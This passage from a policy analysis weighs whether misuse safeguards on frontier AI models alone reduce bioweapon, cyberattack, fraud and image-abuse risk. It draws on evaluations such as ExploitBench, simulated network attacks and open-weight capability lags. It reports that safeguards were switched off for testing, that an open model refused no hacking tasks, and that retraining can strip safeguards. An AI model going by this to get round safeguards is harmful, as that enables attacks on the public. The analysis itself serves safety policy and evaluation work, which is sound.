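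Neither this survey nor the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate forecasts depending on which models are protected. The Institute's closest question was when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030.

Righetti reached a similar figure for F by multiplying several estimates. He took the number of people in various groups, from laboratory biologists to the general public, and multiplied it by the share who could make a virus, the share who would carry out the attack without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. The estimate covers only lone attackers and very small groups. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus and also helped with attack plans,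 the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, which is an F of 0.9 percentage points. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% without this AI help and 0.6% with it, which is an F of 0.5 percentage points.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti drew on the institute's survey data and recruited the superforecasters from people who had answered that survey well. Righetti's estimate of the higher risk is also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to about 13%.

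### How much frontier-only coverage captures

With F at 0.95 points, the model gives the following results.

| Added risk from the best unprotected model (G) | Refused misusers who switch (s) | Added risk that remains | Share of the benefit captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 points (a fifth of F) | All | 0.19 points | 80% |
| 0.76 points (four fifths of F) | All | 0.76 points | 20% |
| 0.76 points (four fifths of F) | Half | 0.38 points | 60% |

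Two people who agree about what the top models can do and how well their safeguards work could still be as far apart as the first two rows if they disagree about the best model without safeguards. The argument can still hold if refused misusers are reluctant to switch, but that reluctance has to be strong. If G is four fifths of F, frontier-only coverage captures 80% only if no more than a quarter of them switch.

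The two estimates in the previous section allow a rough guess at G. Suppose the best protected model would enable half of novices to complete the laboratory tasks, and the best unprotected model a quarter. Based on the forecasts Parry and colleagues collected, F would be 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 points and G would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Even if everyone switched, frontier-only coverage would provide 60% of the benefit.

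Righetti's figures support almost the same conclusion. Halving each AI-related increase in the calculation reduces the added risk from about 1.0 points to about 0.4. The added risk falls by more than half because AI increases two factors that are multiplied together. It enables more people to make a virus, and Righetti assumes that more people will also want to try once they know that AI makes success more likely. This slightly favours the frontier-only argument, since a weaker model increases both factors by less. But nobody has shown that the best unprotected model gives only half as much help as the best protected one. If it gives nine tenths as much, the multiplication makes little difference.

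Capturing 80% may not be enough either. Righetti's full increase corresponds to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, averaged over many years with no epidemic and the rare year with millions of deaths. The remaining fifth is 2,400 deaths a year, and if extending coverage could prevent them, it would justify considerable expense.

### When safeguards leak

Real safeguards fail some of the time. Let l be the share of misusers who get past the safeguards on the frontier models. They receive the full help of those models and have no reason to go elsewhere. Of the remaining share, 1 − l, a fraction s switch to the best unprotected model. The added risk under frontier-only coverage is then

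lF + (1 − l)sG

Now suppose that the developer of the second model protects it too, with safeguards that stop a share e of the people who come to it. The leak at the frontier is the same as before, but the other term shrinks to (1 − l)s(1 − e)G. Extending coverage is therefore worth

(1 − l) × s × e × G

Because these factors are multiplied, a low value for any one makes extending safeguards nearly worthless. If most people can get past the frontier safeguards, few need a second model. If the second model has open weights and people can strip its safeguards in an afternoon, e may be close to zero against anyone determined.

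A developer or regulator with limited money may have to choose between improving the frontier safeguards and extending them to other models. Suppose the frontier safeguards stop half of misusers, everyone they stop switches to the second model, and new safeguards on that model would stop half of those who switch. The table shows how many percentage points of yearly risk each option would remove.

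| Option | If G is 0.19 | If G is 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the frontier leak, from 50% to 25% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Extend coverage to the second model | 0.05 | 0.19 |

It is better to fix the frontier first when the second model is much less dangerous. If the second model is nearly as dangerous, the effort is better spent there, because better frontier safeguards mostly send people to a model that serves them almost as well. Each effort also makes the other more useful. With G at 0.76 and the frontier leak cut to 5%, extending coverage would remove 0.36 points instead of 0.19, because almost everyone would then depend on the second model. A company that makes its own models much harder to misuse therefore gives others a stronger reason to protect theirs.

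### Why the returns need not diminish

The calculation so far assumes that people give up when they find the second model protected, but they may try a third. The value of protecting each further model doesn't necessarily fall, even though each is less capable than the one before.

In a hypothetical case, three unprotected models would add 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 points of risk if misusers relied on them. Misusers in this case always use the best model that is still unprotected, and safeguards work perfectly.

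| Models protected | Added risk from the best one left | Gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | |
| The best | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The best two | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0 | 0.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from protecting the second model. The gain from protecting each model is the difference between what it adds and what the next most capable model adds, so the gain is small when the two are similar and large when they are far apart. If the three models added 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 points instead, the gains would be 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the frontier-only argument depends on this pattern. If ten models each added 0.7 points, protecting nine of them would achieve nothing, because the tenth would still add 0.7.

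Early results can mislead anyone judging a safeguard policy. A regulator who protected the best model in the table and saw the risk fall by only 0.1 points might conclude that further coverage was a waste of money and stop, even though the next step would reduce the risk the most.

Misusers could also combine several models to do more than the best unprotected model alone would allow. Combining models would have made little difference in SecureBio's refusal tests, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered almost every dangerous prompt that any model answered.

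Economists met the same problem in the study of public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. They usually assumed that the community gets the sum of its members' contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Only the largest contribution counts under the best-shot rule, and only the smallest counts under the weakest-link rule, so each person in effect has a veto over the total. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction gives the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is what the community gets. A sea wall follows the weakest-link rule because water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest is.

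If misusers can switch freely between equally capable models, the public is only as safe as the least protected model makes it. When models differ in ability, the weak link is the one that adds the most risk with its safeguards in place. That may not be the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that knows no virology is harmless in that field even if it answers every question. Protecting the best model also has some value, even when less protected models are available, if some misusers give up after a refusal.

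The weakest-link rule has the advantage of discouraging people from leaving the effort to others, because the smallest contribution decides the outcome and nobody can rely on a neighbour to make up for their own neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would leave the effort to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. The weakest-link rule applies to developers of similar models.

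However, AI developers have weaker reasons to contribute than people who live behind the same sea wall. A company suffers very little of the harm from an epidemic its model helps cause, and it may attract customers by refusing fewer requests. If it expects a rival to leave an equally capable model unprotected, it can also reasonably doubt that its own safeguards will protect anyone. Each company might be willing to add safeguards if the others did, but unwilling to go first.

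### Screening DNA orders as a second layer

Screening DNA orders avoids part of this problem because it applies regardless of which model the customer used, if any. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes how the supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and, if it finds a match, checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

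If DNA screening stops the same share of attacks whichever model the attacker used, F and G both shrink by that share. Frontier-only coverage then captures the same proportion of the benefit as before, but wider coverage has less risk left to remove. If G is 0.76 points and everyone switches, perfect safeguards on the second model are worth 0.76 points without screening and 0.15 points with screening that stops 80% of attacks. Good screening therefore weakens the case for extending AI safeguards, at least for harms that require someone to buy DNA, but it does not prevent fraud or cyberattacks.

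DNA screening may work better against users of some models than others. Righetti includes getting round this screening among the ways AI could help with attack plans. If only the most capable models can give that help, screening reduces G by more than F, and frontier-only coverage looks better. But Stewart warns that specialised biological design tools could also alter dangerous sequences to evade screening, and in Reflection's test the open-weight model Beam sometimes managed to disguise sequences.

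Screening is weak partly because suppliers look for known sequences. The US list of regulated agents and toxins has only 63 entries, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, and a sequence that AI designs in future may match none of them. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* explains that software can already design proteins that resemble a dangerous one in shape and properties but have a very different sequence, though researchers have confirmed in the laboratory that only some of these work. Newer screening tools check what a piece of DNA resembles and also try to predict what it does. Stewart cites a test suggesting that developers could patch such tools to catch most sequences disguised with current AI.

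Customers can also get round the checks in simpler ways. They can split an order between companies so that none sees the whole sequence. Some laboratories can avoid suppliers by buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Most suppliers belong to a consortium whose members promise to screen, but membership is voluntary, and the cost of screening discourages others from joining.

US policy has relied mainly on the government's power as a funder. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades of largely voluntary effort, followed by a Biden administration framework that required recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that comply. A Trump administration order then put more emphasis on enforcement and wider coverage. Funding conditions do not bind customers who take no federal money. The Belfer Center recommends compulsory screening of all orders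 longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), including private ones, with customer checks and mandatory reports when a customer fails them.

Screening is itself a weakest-link problem, since a customer turned away by one supplier can try another, perhaps in a different country. The experts in the 2025 study forecast a risk of 0.4% for a scenario in which the major economies had all made screening compulsory, which would prevent much of this. Still, a DNA company controls its own service and can start screening whenever the law requires it.

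## Which harms need a highly capable model

Safeguarding only the most capable models works best when the best unprotected model is much less dangerous than the best protected one. That difference depends on the harm. A small model can write a convincing scam email, but in July 2026 the strongest open-weight model that government testers examined could not produce any complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

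### Three shapes of curve

For any harm, one can draw a graph with a model's capability along the bottom and the added risk up the side. Three simple shapes cover most of the disagreement:

- **Step.** Models below a certain level add almost nothing, and models above it add a great deal.
- **Slope.** Every gain in capability adds some risk.
- **Plateau.** Small models already add most of the risk, and better ones add little more.

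Suppose the best protected model scores 100 on some scale of ability and the best unprotected one scores 80, and these scores later rise to 120 and 95. If safeguards work perfectly and every misuser who is refused switches to the best unprotected model, covering only frontier models captures 1 − G/F of the benefit, as before.

| Shape | Captured at 100 and 80 | Captured at 120 and 95 |
|---|---|---|
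| Step at 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Slope (risk proportional to score) | 20% | 21% |
| Plateau from 30 upwards | 0% | 0% |

Safeguards limited to the most capable models can prevent nearly all of a harm only if the harm requires a threshold level of capability. That protection can then fail all at once, when a model without safeguards reaches the threshold. If the harm instead grows gradually with capability, the share these safeguards cover hardly changes as long as models with and without them improve at a similar rate.

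Most crimes involve several tasks, and the help a model gives with each task changes differently as models become more capable. AI adds the most risk by helping with the task that the criminal could not have managed otherwise. A sharp rise in test performance between weaker and stronger models may also correspond to a smaller rise in actual harm, because a criminal who can't get a working exploit from a weaker model may be able to buy one.

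### Writing exploits

To attack a program through a bug, someone must write an exploit, which is code that uses the bug to do something the program should not allow. ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, divides this work into 16 checkpoints. The model must first make V8 run the faulty code and then crash. Next it must gain control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain attacks, and then reach memory outside it. At the final checkpoint, the model can run any code, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution.

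*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave each model 41 known bugs and 300 turns to work on each one. The model saw a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. The bugs are hard to exploit, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each. The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly every bug and often crashed the program. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, achieved arbitrary code execution, on one bug and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, achieved it on 18 bugs.

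Several public models made progress on one type of bug, but none did on bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which require reasoning about how the engine rewrites code while it runs. Mythos Preview succeeded on both types. One would expect this if writing exploits takes a certain level of reasoning, and a model that reaches that level can do it for any type of bug.

In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026). But Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. A model that can only crash a browser is of little use to a criminal who needs to take it over.

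The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the test, so the results correspond closely to F and G in the simple model. G was close to zero for this task, but it may not have been exactly zero, since a model that succeeds on 7% of such bugs would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not affect the result, because they did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

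However, V8 is unusually well defended, and most software is easier to attack. A model may be able to write exploits for a neglected office printer long before it can write them for V8. Each target would then have its own capability threshold, and the risk across all software would rise more gradually as models improve. The July result supports covering only the most capable models for attacks on the best-defended software, but it is weaker evidence about other software.

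### Attacking a whole network

The same evaluation included The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable American models step 28.5.

Partial progress is more useful here than in exploit writing, because an intruder who gets halfway through a network may already have found passwords or files worth stealing. If damage were proportional to the number of steps completed, G would be about 60% of F, and frontier-only coverage would capture about 40% of the benefit. If only a complete takeover counted, it would capture about 85%, based on Kimi K3 finishing the attack in one of ten attempts and the two best closed models in earlier tests finishing it in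 six and seven.

CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks differ from the simulation, The Last Ones, in ways that mostly make an attack harder. The simulation has no defenders who respond and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end. The institutes called the results preliminary because they ran only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3.

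Most of that gap closed in less than five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it. A successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

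Anthropic has stronger models than Mythos 5, so its restrictions still keep some abilities from attackers. But anyone with the hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro can now get the abilities of June's best models. The new networks test long, multi-step attacks, so the result does not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can also write the V8 exploits that Kimi K3 could not.

### Finding bugs

Someone has to find an unknown bug before anyone can exploit it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it restricted access to organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in critical software. Anthropic showcased two bugs that the model had found. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an outsider take full control of a machine sharing files over a network. The other was a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

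Within two days, the security company AISLE argued that far cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function and some background on how the system uses it. All eight flagged the bug, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD bug was harder, and only one of the eight worked out the whole problem.

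A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a bug in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort tested this and found that several models did the same. The table shows the results for the five open-weight models that took all three tests.

| Model | Flagged the FreeBSD bug | Recognised that the fixed code was safe | Explained the OpenBSD bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | Fully |
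| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | Partly |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | No |

If a model reports a bug whether or not there is one, its report is not evidence that it found anything. The test was also much easier than Mythos Preview's task, because someone had already picked out the right function from a huge body of code. Some prompts contained hints, such as suggesting that the model consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps around. Fort acknowledged these limits and called the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search.

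AISLE also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It runs its own system for finding and fixing bugs, and it argues that the system around a model matters more than the model.

Semgrep, another security company, gave models less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Five models received the whole file containing each bug and had eight attempts to find it. None identified either bug correctly. On the OpenBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the bug every time, while the cheaper Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight attempts but made it the main finding only once. When the researchers supplied only the faulty FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified part of the mechanism in every attempt, and Qwen did so in six of eight.

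Three of the five models Semgrep tested were the flagship products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they failed on the whole files too. Semgrep's result is therefore weak evidence that bug finding needs a frontier model, though it is sometimes used to support that claim. If there was a jump in capability, it was between Mythos Preview and every public model, open or closed. Other testers got better results from public models with a different method. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reported that both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD bug, though only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD one.

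AISLE responded by building a scanner that does the searching. Fort's *System Over Model* describes it as a short program that goes through a codebase one file at a time. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does, then looks for bugs, then reviews its own findings several times. Using this scanner, gpt-oss-120b detected the FreeBSD bug in all three runs and correctly reported nothing in the fixed version. The smaller gpt-oss-20b detected the bug in two of three runs.

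The company then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-5.4 nano. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with help from coding assistants, and some were real bugs that nobody had reported. Model use for all the experiments cost under $100. But Fort expected the scanner to miss most of the OpenSSL bugs that AISLE's full system had found, and did not report that the scanner found the showcase OpenBSD bug.

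In *System Over Model, Tested*, the outside researcher clearbluejar tried the scanner on two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. The first runs, over about 50 FreeBSD files, seemed to miss the showcase bug, but on repeated runs Gemma 4 31B caught it in the relevant file 17 times out of 17. False alarms were the bigger problem. Only one of the 30 bugs Gemma reported in the first run was real, and it was not the showcase bug. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the list to five, and it kept the showcase bug when the researcher fed that in separately.

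A later comparison, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), tested models on four codebases with 144 confirmed instances of a website flaw that lets a user see someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos found 20 of them, or 13.9%, while the open-weight Kimi K3 found 24.4% and GLM-5.2 found 16.0%. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, the most of any model tested without Semgrep's own software.

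Semgrep found that an open-weight model beat Mythos, but the comparison was not quite fair to Mythos, which was available only inside an Anthropic security product that looks for many kinds of bug at once. Semgrep also graded Mythos's answers by a different method. Results depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three setups as in the worst. Semgrep sells one of the setups it tested, but the open-weight model's win over Mythos does not promote that product.

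These results suggest that cheap models already find simple bugs about as well as more capable ones, provided that someone supplies a decent scanner, and AISLE has published one for free. Greater capability seems to help with subtle bugs, but unevenly, and the best model for one bug may be poor at another. Safeguards that cover only frontier models therefore do little to stop people finding simple bugs. False alarms slow attackers down as well as defenders, but an attacker needs only one real bug, whereas a defender wants to find them all.

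The two companies disagree less about exploits. Semgrep's *Mythos* identifies writing exploits as the model's biggest advance, and Fort accepted that writing them may depend more on frontier models. Mythos Preview fit its FreeBSD attack into the available space by delivering it in 15 separate requests. None of the eight models in AISLE's first test came up with this method. Some suggested other routes, but AISLE did not try them out. If developers have to choose, safeguards against writing exploits will probably keep more capability from attackers than safeguards against finding bugs.

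### Novices in the laboratory

General models passed most people's level of biological knowledge some time ago. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), a Scale AI study of work done on a computer, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the users were limiting the results.

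Practical work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about, which found no significant benefit from AI. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the result.

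There were signs of a smaller effect. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

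The AI group did worst relative to expectations on tasks where the models had to be exactly right. To assemble DNA, participants had to order specific fragments and chemicals, and the models often gave them wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Better models may give correct sequences fairly soon, but it is less obvious that they will teach someone to handle cells without contaminating them. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who could gain more from AI than novices because they are better at spotting wrong answers.

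The trial tested the leading models of mid-2025 as a group, so it can't show whether a better model would have helped much more or a worse one much less. The help a model gives may stay flat up to that level of capability and then rise steeply, in which case safeguarding only frontier models would be valuable until models without safeguards reached the point where the rise begins. The open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 already rank above GPT-5, which came out during the trial, so a disappointing result for 2025 models is weak reassurance about today's best open-weight models. A new trial comparing a group using a frontier model with a group using an open-weight model would reveal far more about which models need safeguards than a repeat with frontier models alone.

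### Specialised biological models

Safeguards that cover only the most capable models leave out most of the specialised tools that design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which only 3.2% have any documented safeguards. The share is 95% among frontier language models and 1.4% among biological models that are not language models.

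Software collected most of the data, but people checked every model that appeared to have safeguards. The survey may therefore have missed some safeguards, but it is unlikely to have counted any that don't exist. BISI's figure of 3%, from a different survey, is almost the same.

Few existing safeguards on biology-specific models would stop a determined user. Among the models that have any, 65% rely on safety training, 35% rely on filtered training data, and only 6% filter requests or answers as people use them. Evo 2, a DNA model, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, were trained without sequences from certain viruses, but users can retrain them on the missing data.

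Most biological AI tools could do little harm. A model that predicts how well a drug binds to its target doesn't need safeguards against being used to cause a pandemic. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 as a high concern and another 15 as needing individual review. Some of the 13 can predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

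Training compute is a poor guide to which biological tools are dangerous. Reported figures range from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on good data than on compute. A rule for these tools would have to be based on what each one does and what data it was trained on.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reached a similar conclusion from a sceptical position. They found no good evidence at the time that language models helped would-be attackers more than the internet did, and they recommended focusing on specialised tools rather than all general models. They also stressed that these tools were limited, since predicted protein structures were often less useful than measured ones for designing drugs, and a design on a screen was still a long way from a working pathogen. The evidence on language models has changed since then,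 as Zhang's results show, but this last limitation remains.

Until recently, biological tools were hard to use, which gave some protection against misuse. General AI agents are making them easier to use. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that an agent can help someone choose a tool, run it and interpret the output, and that agents have already done the first parts of this in tests. Agents might also help people get around the restrictions on tools that are not openly available. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts could use agents to try out far more designs than before.

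Frontier-only safeguards can therefore limit who uses biological tools, which is not apparent from the figures on those tools alone. If a novice needs a frontier agent's help to use a protein design tool, the agent's refusal keeps the novice from using the tool. A refusal does not stop an expert who can run the tool unaided, and it will no longer stop novices once an open-weight agent can give them the same help.

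### Fraud and sexual image abuse

Beyond a certain level of capability, better models probably add little to the harm from fraud and sexual image abuse. A small open-weight model on a laptop can write a fluent, plausible scam email in most major languages. Once a message is good enough to fool its target, better writing gains the fraudster very little. It also does not help the fraudster find victims or move stolen money through bank accounts.

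Fraud is also harder for safeguards to detect, because a request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice is real. Even a strict model will therefore write many of the messages that a fraudster needs. Monitoring can help, since one account that sends thousands of such requests looks suspicious, but it only works if the developer hosts the model.

More capable models could still add to fraud by acting as agents that research each victim and keep up thousands of conversations for weeks. This requires reliability over long tasks, where the best models have had an advantage. The harm from this kind of fraud may therefore rise gradually with capability, and safeguards on only the most capable models would help more against it than against the writing of scam messages.

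Sexual image abuse includes fake nude pictures of real people and synthetic images of child sexual abuse. It relies mainly on image generators, many of which are separate from the top-ranked chatbots. Stability AI released one, Stable Diffusion, with open weights in August 2022. It runs on an ordinary gaming computer, and users can fine-tune it on a few photographs of one person. A fake picture that convinces classmates harms the victim even if a newer model could have made a sharper one. A rule that covered only the most capable language models would not cover software like Stable Diffusion.

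Safeguards on popular services still matter, because many people who would misuse a phone app would never install an image generator and learn to run it. In the simple model, this makes s (the share of refused misusers who switch) low, even though G is almost as high as F. For these harms, ease of access may therefore be a better guide than capability to which models need safeguards.

This argument is based on what the crimes require. Records of the software police find on offenders' devices would test it more directly, and could show that a few well-known models are used in most of the abuse.

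### Frontier-only coverage by harm

| Harm | Likely shape of the curve | Likely value of frontier-only coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for well-defended software | Step | High until an unprotected model passes the step. Kimi K3 had not in July 2026 |
| Attacks on weakly defended networks | Slope | Moderate in July 2026, lower since Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Finding simple bugs | Plateau, given a good scanner | Low |
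| Finding subtle bugs | Uneven slope | Moderate but uncertain |
| Helping novices make a known virus | Nearly flat up to mid-2025 models, unknown beyond | High if a steep rise lies ahead of unprotected models, otherwise low |
| Misuse of specialised biological tools | Depends on the tool more than on general ability | Low against experts, higher against novices who need an agent |
| Fraud | Plateau for messages, perhaps a slope for automated campaigns | Low for messages, moderate for campaigns |
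| Sexual image abuse | Plateau | Low, and mostly from stopping casual users |

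## How long frontier-only protection lasts

When a harm requires a highly capable model, safeguards on frontier models prevent it only until an unprotected model becomes capable enough. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by two to ten months, depending on the test. Even a few months' delay avoids some harm, and it avoids much more if defenders use the time to fix their systems. The maker of Firefox did this quickly, but many smaller software projects struggled to.

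### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match the capabilities of the best closed-weight model. Researchers measure it by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model on a test, then counting the time between the two release dates.

Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher, at 153.5, and came out five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But GPT-5, which was more than eight months older than Kimi K2.6, scored only 1.6 points lower. A small error in one score can therefore change the estimated lag by several months, so an average over many models is more reliable than any single comparison.

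Epoch AI's average lag of four months covers January to May 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months.

These figures measure past lags. Someone planning defences wants to know how long an unprotected model will take to match today's best model, which may be different. The open models in Epoch AI's 2026 comparison were also 8 points behind the best closed models of the time. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year, and at that rate it takes almost seven months to gain 8 points. If closed models have recently improved faster than usual and open models don't speed up too, the next lag will be longer than the last.

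*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made a similar comparison with a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. An open model's lag is therefore shortest on the day of its release, and the average over the year is longer.

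Assuming that the gap will keep closing is also risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin used open models' past catch-up times to forecast that a frontier-level open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka estimated that the best open model was three months behind the frontier.

### The lag in cyberattack

The most detailed cyber estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. It put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

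AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. A technically minded person with little security experience could solve 18 of them, while 8 normally require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

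The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. AISI gives these results less weight because they come from a small number of simulations. A model may also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the skill to carry out the next step.

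The open models were much cheaper than the closed ones. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI based these figures on advertised prices, so actual costs may vary. If they are roughly right, an attacker could run DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. When an ability reaches open-weight models, people who couldn't afford to use it on a large scale before may be able to.

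Other measurements mostly fall in the same range. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" because Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June.

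Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in cyber than in general ability, but CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and only four months behind in cyber.

### Why the estimates disagree

Open models appear further behind the frontier when the test questions are private. In 2026, they were about four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Developers can train a model on published questions, or on very similar tasks, and its score will then overstate how well it handles new problems. Attackers mostly face new problems, so the longer lag may be more relevant to misuse.

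However, some errors make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the score. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions. OpenAI, for instance, has seen part of the mathematics test FrontierMath.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On those 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. But AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities shrank over much of the same period.

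The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, with a score of 84.5%. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. It trailed both models on ExploitBench, where a model has to build the attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

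Testers also differ in how hard they try to get the best out of a model. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks its results slightly understate what those models can do. Attackers can keep improving the software around an open-weight model for months after its release, so an early test may miss abilities they find later.

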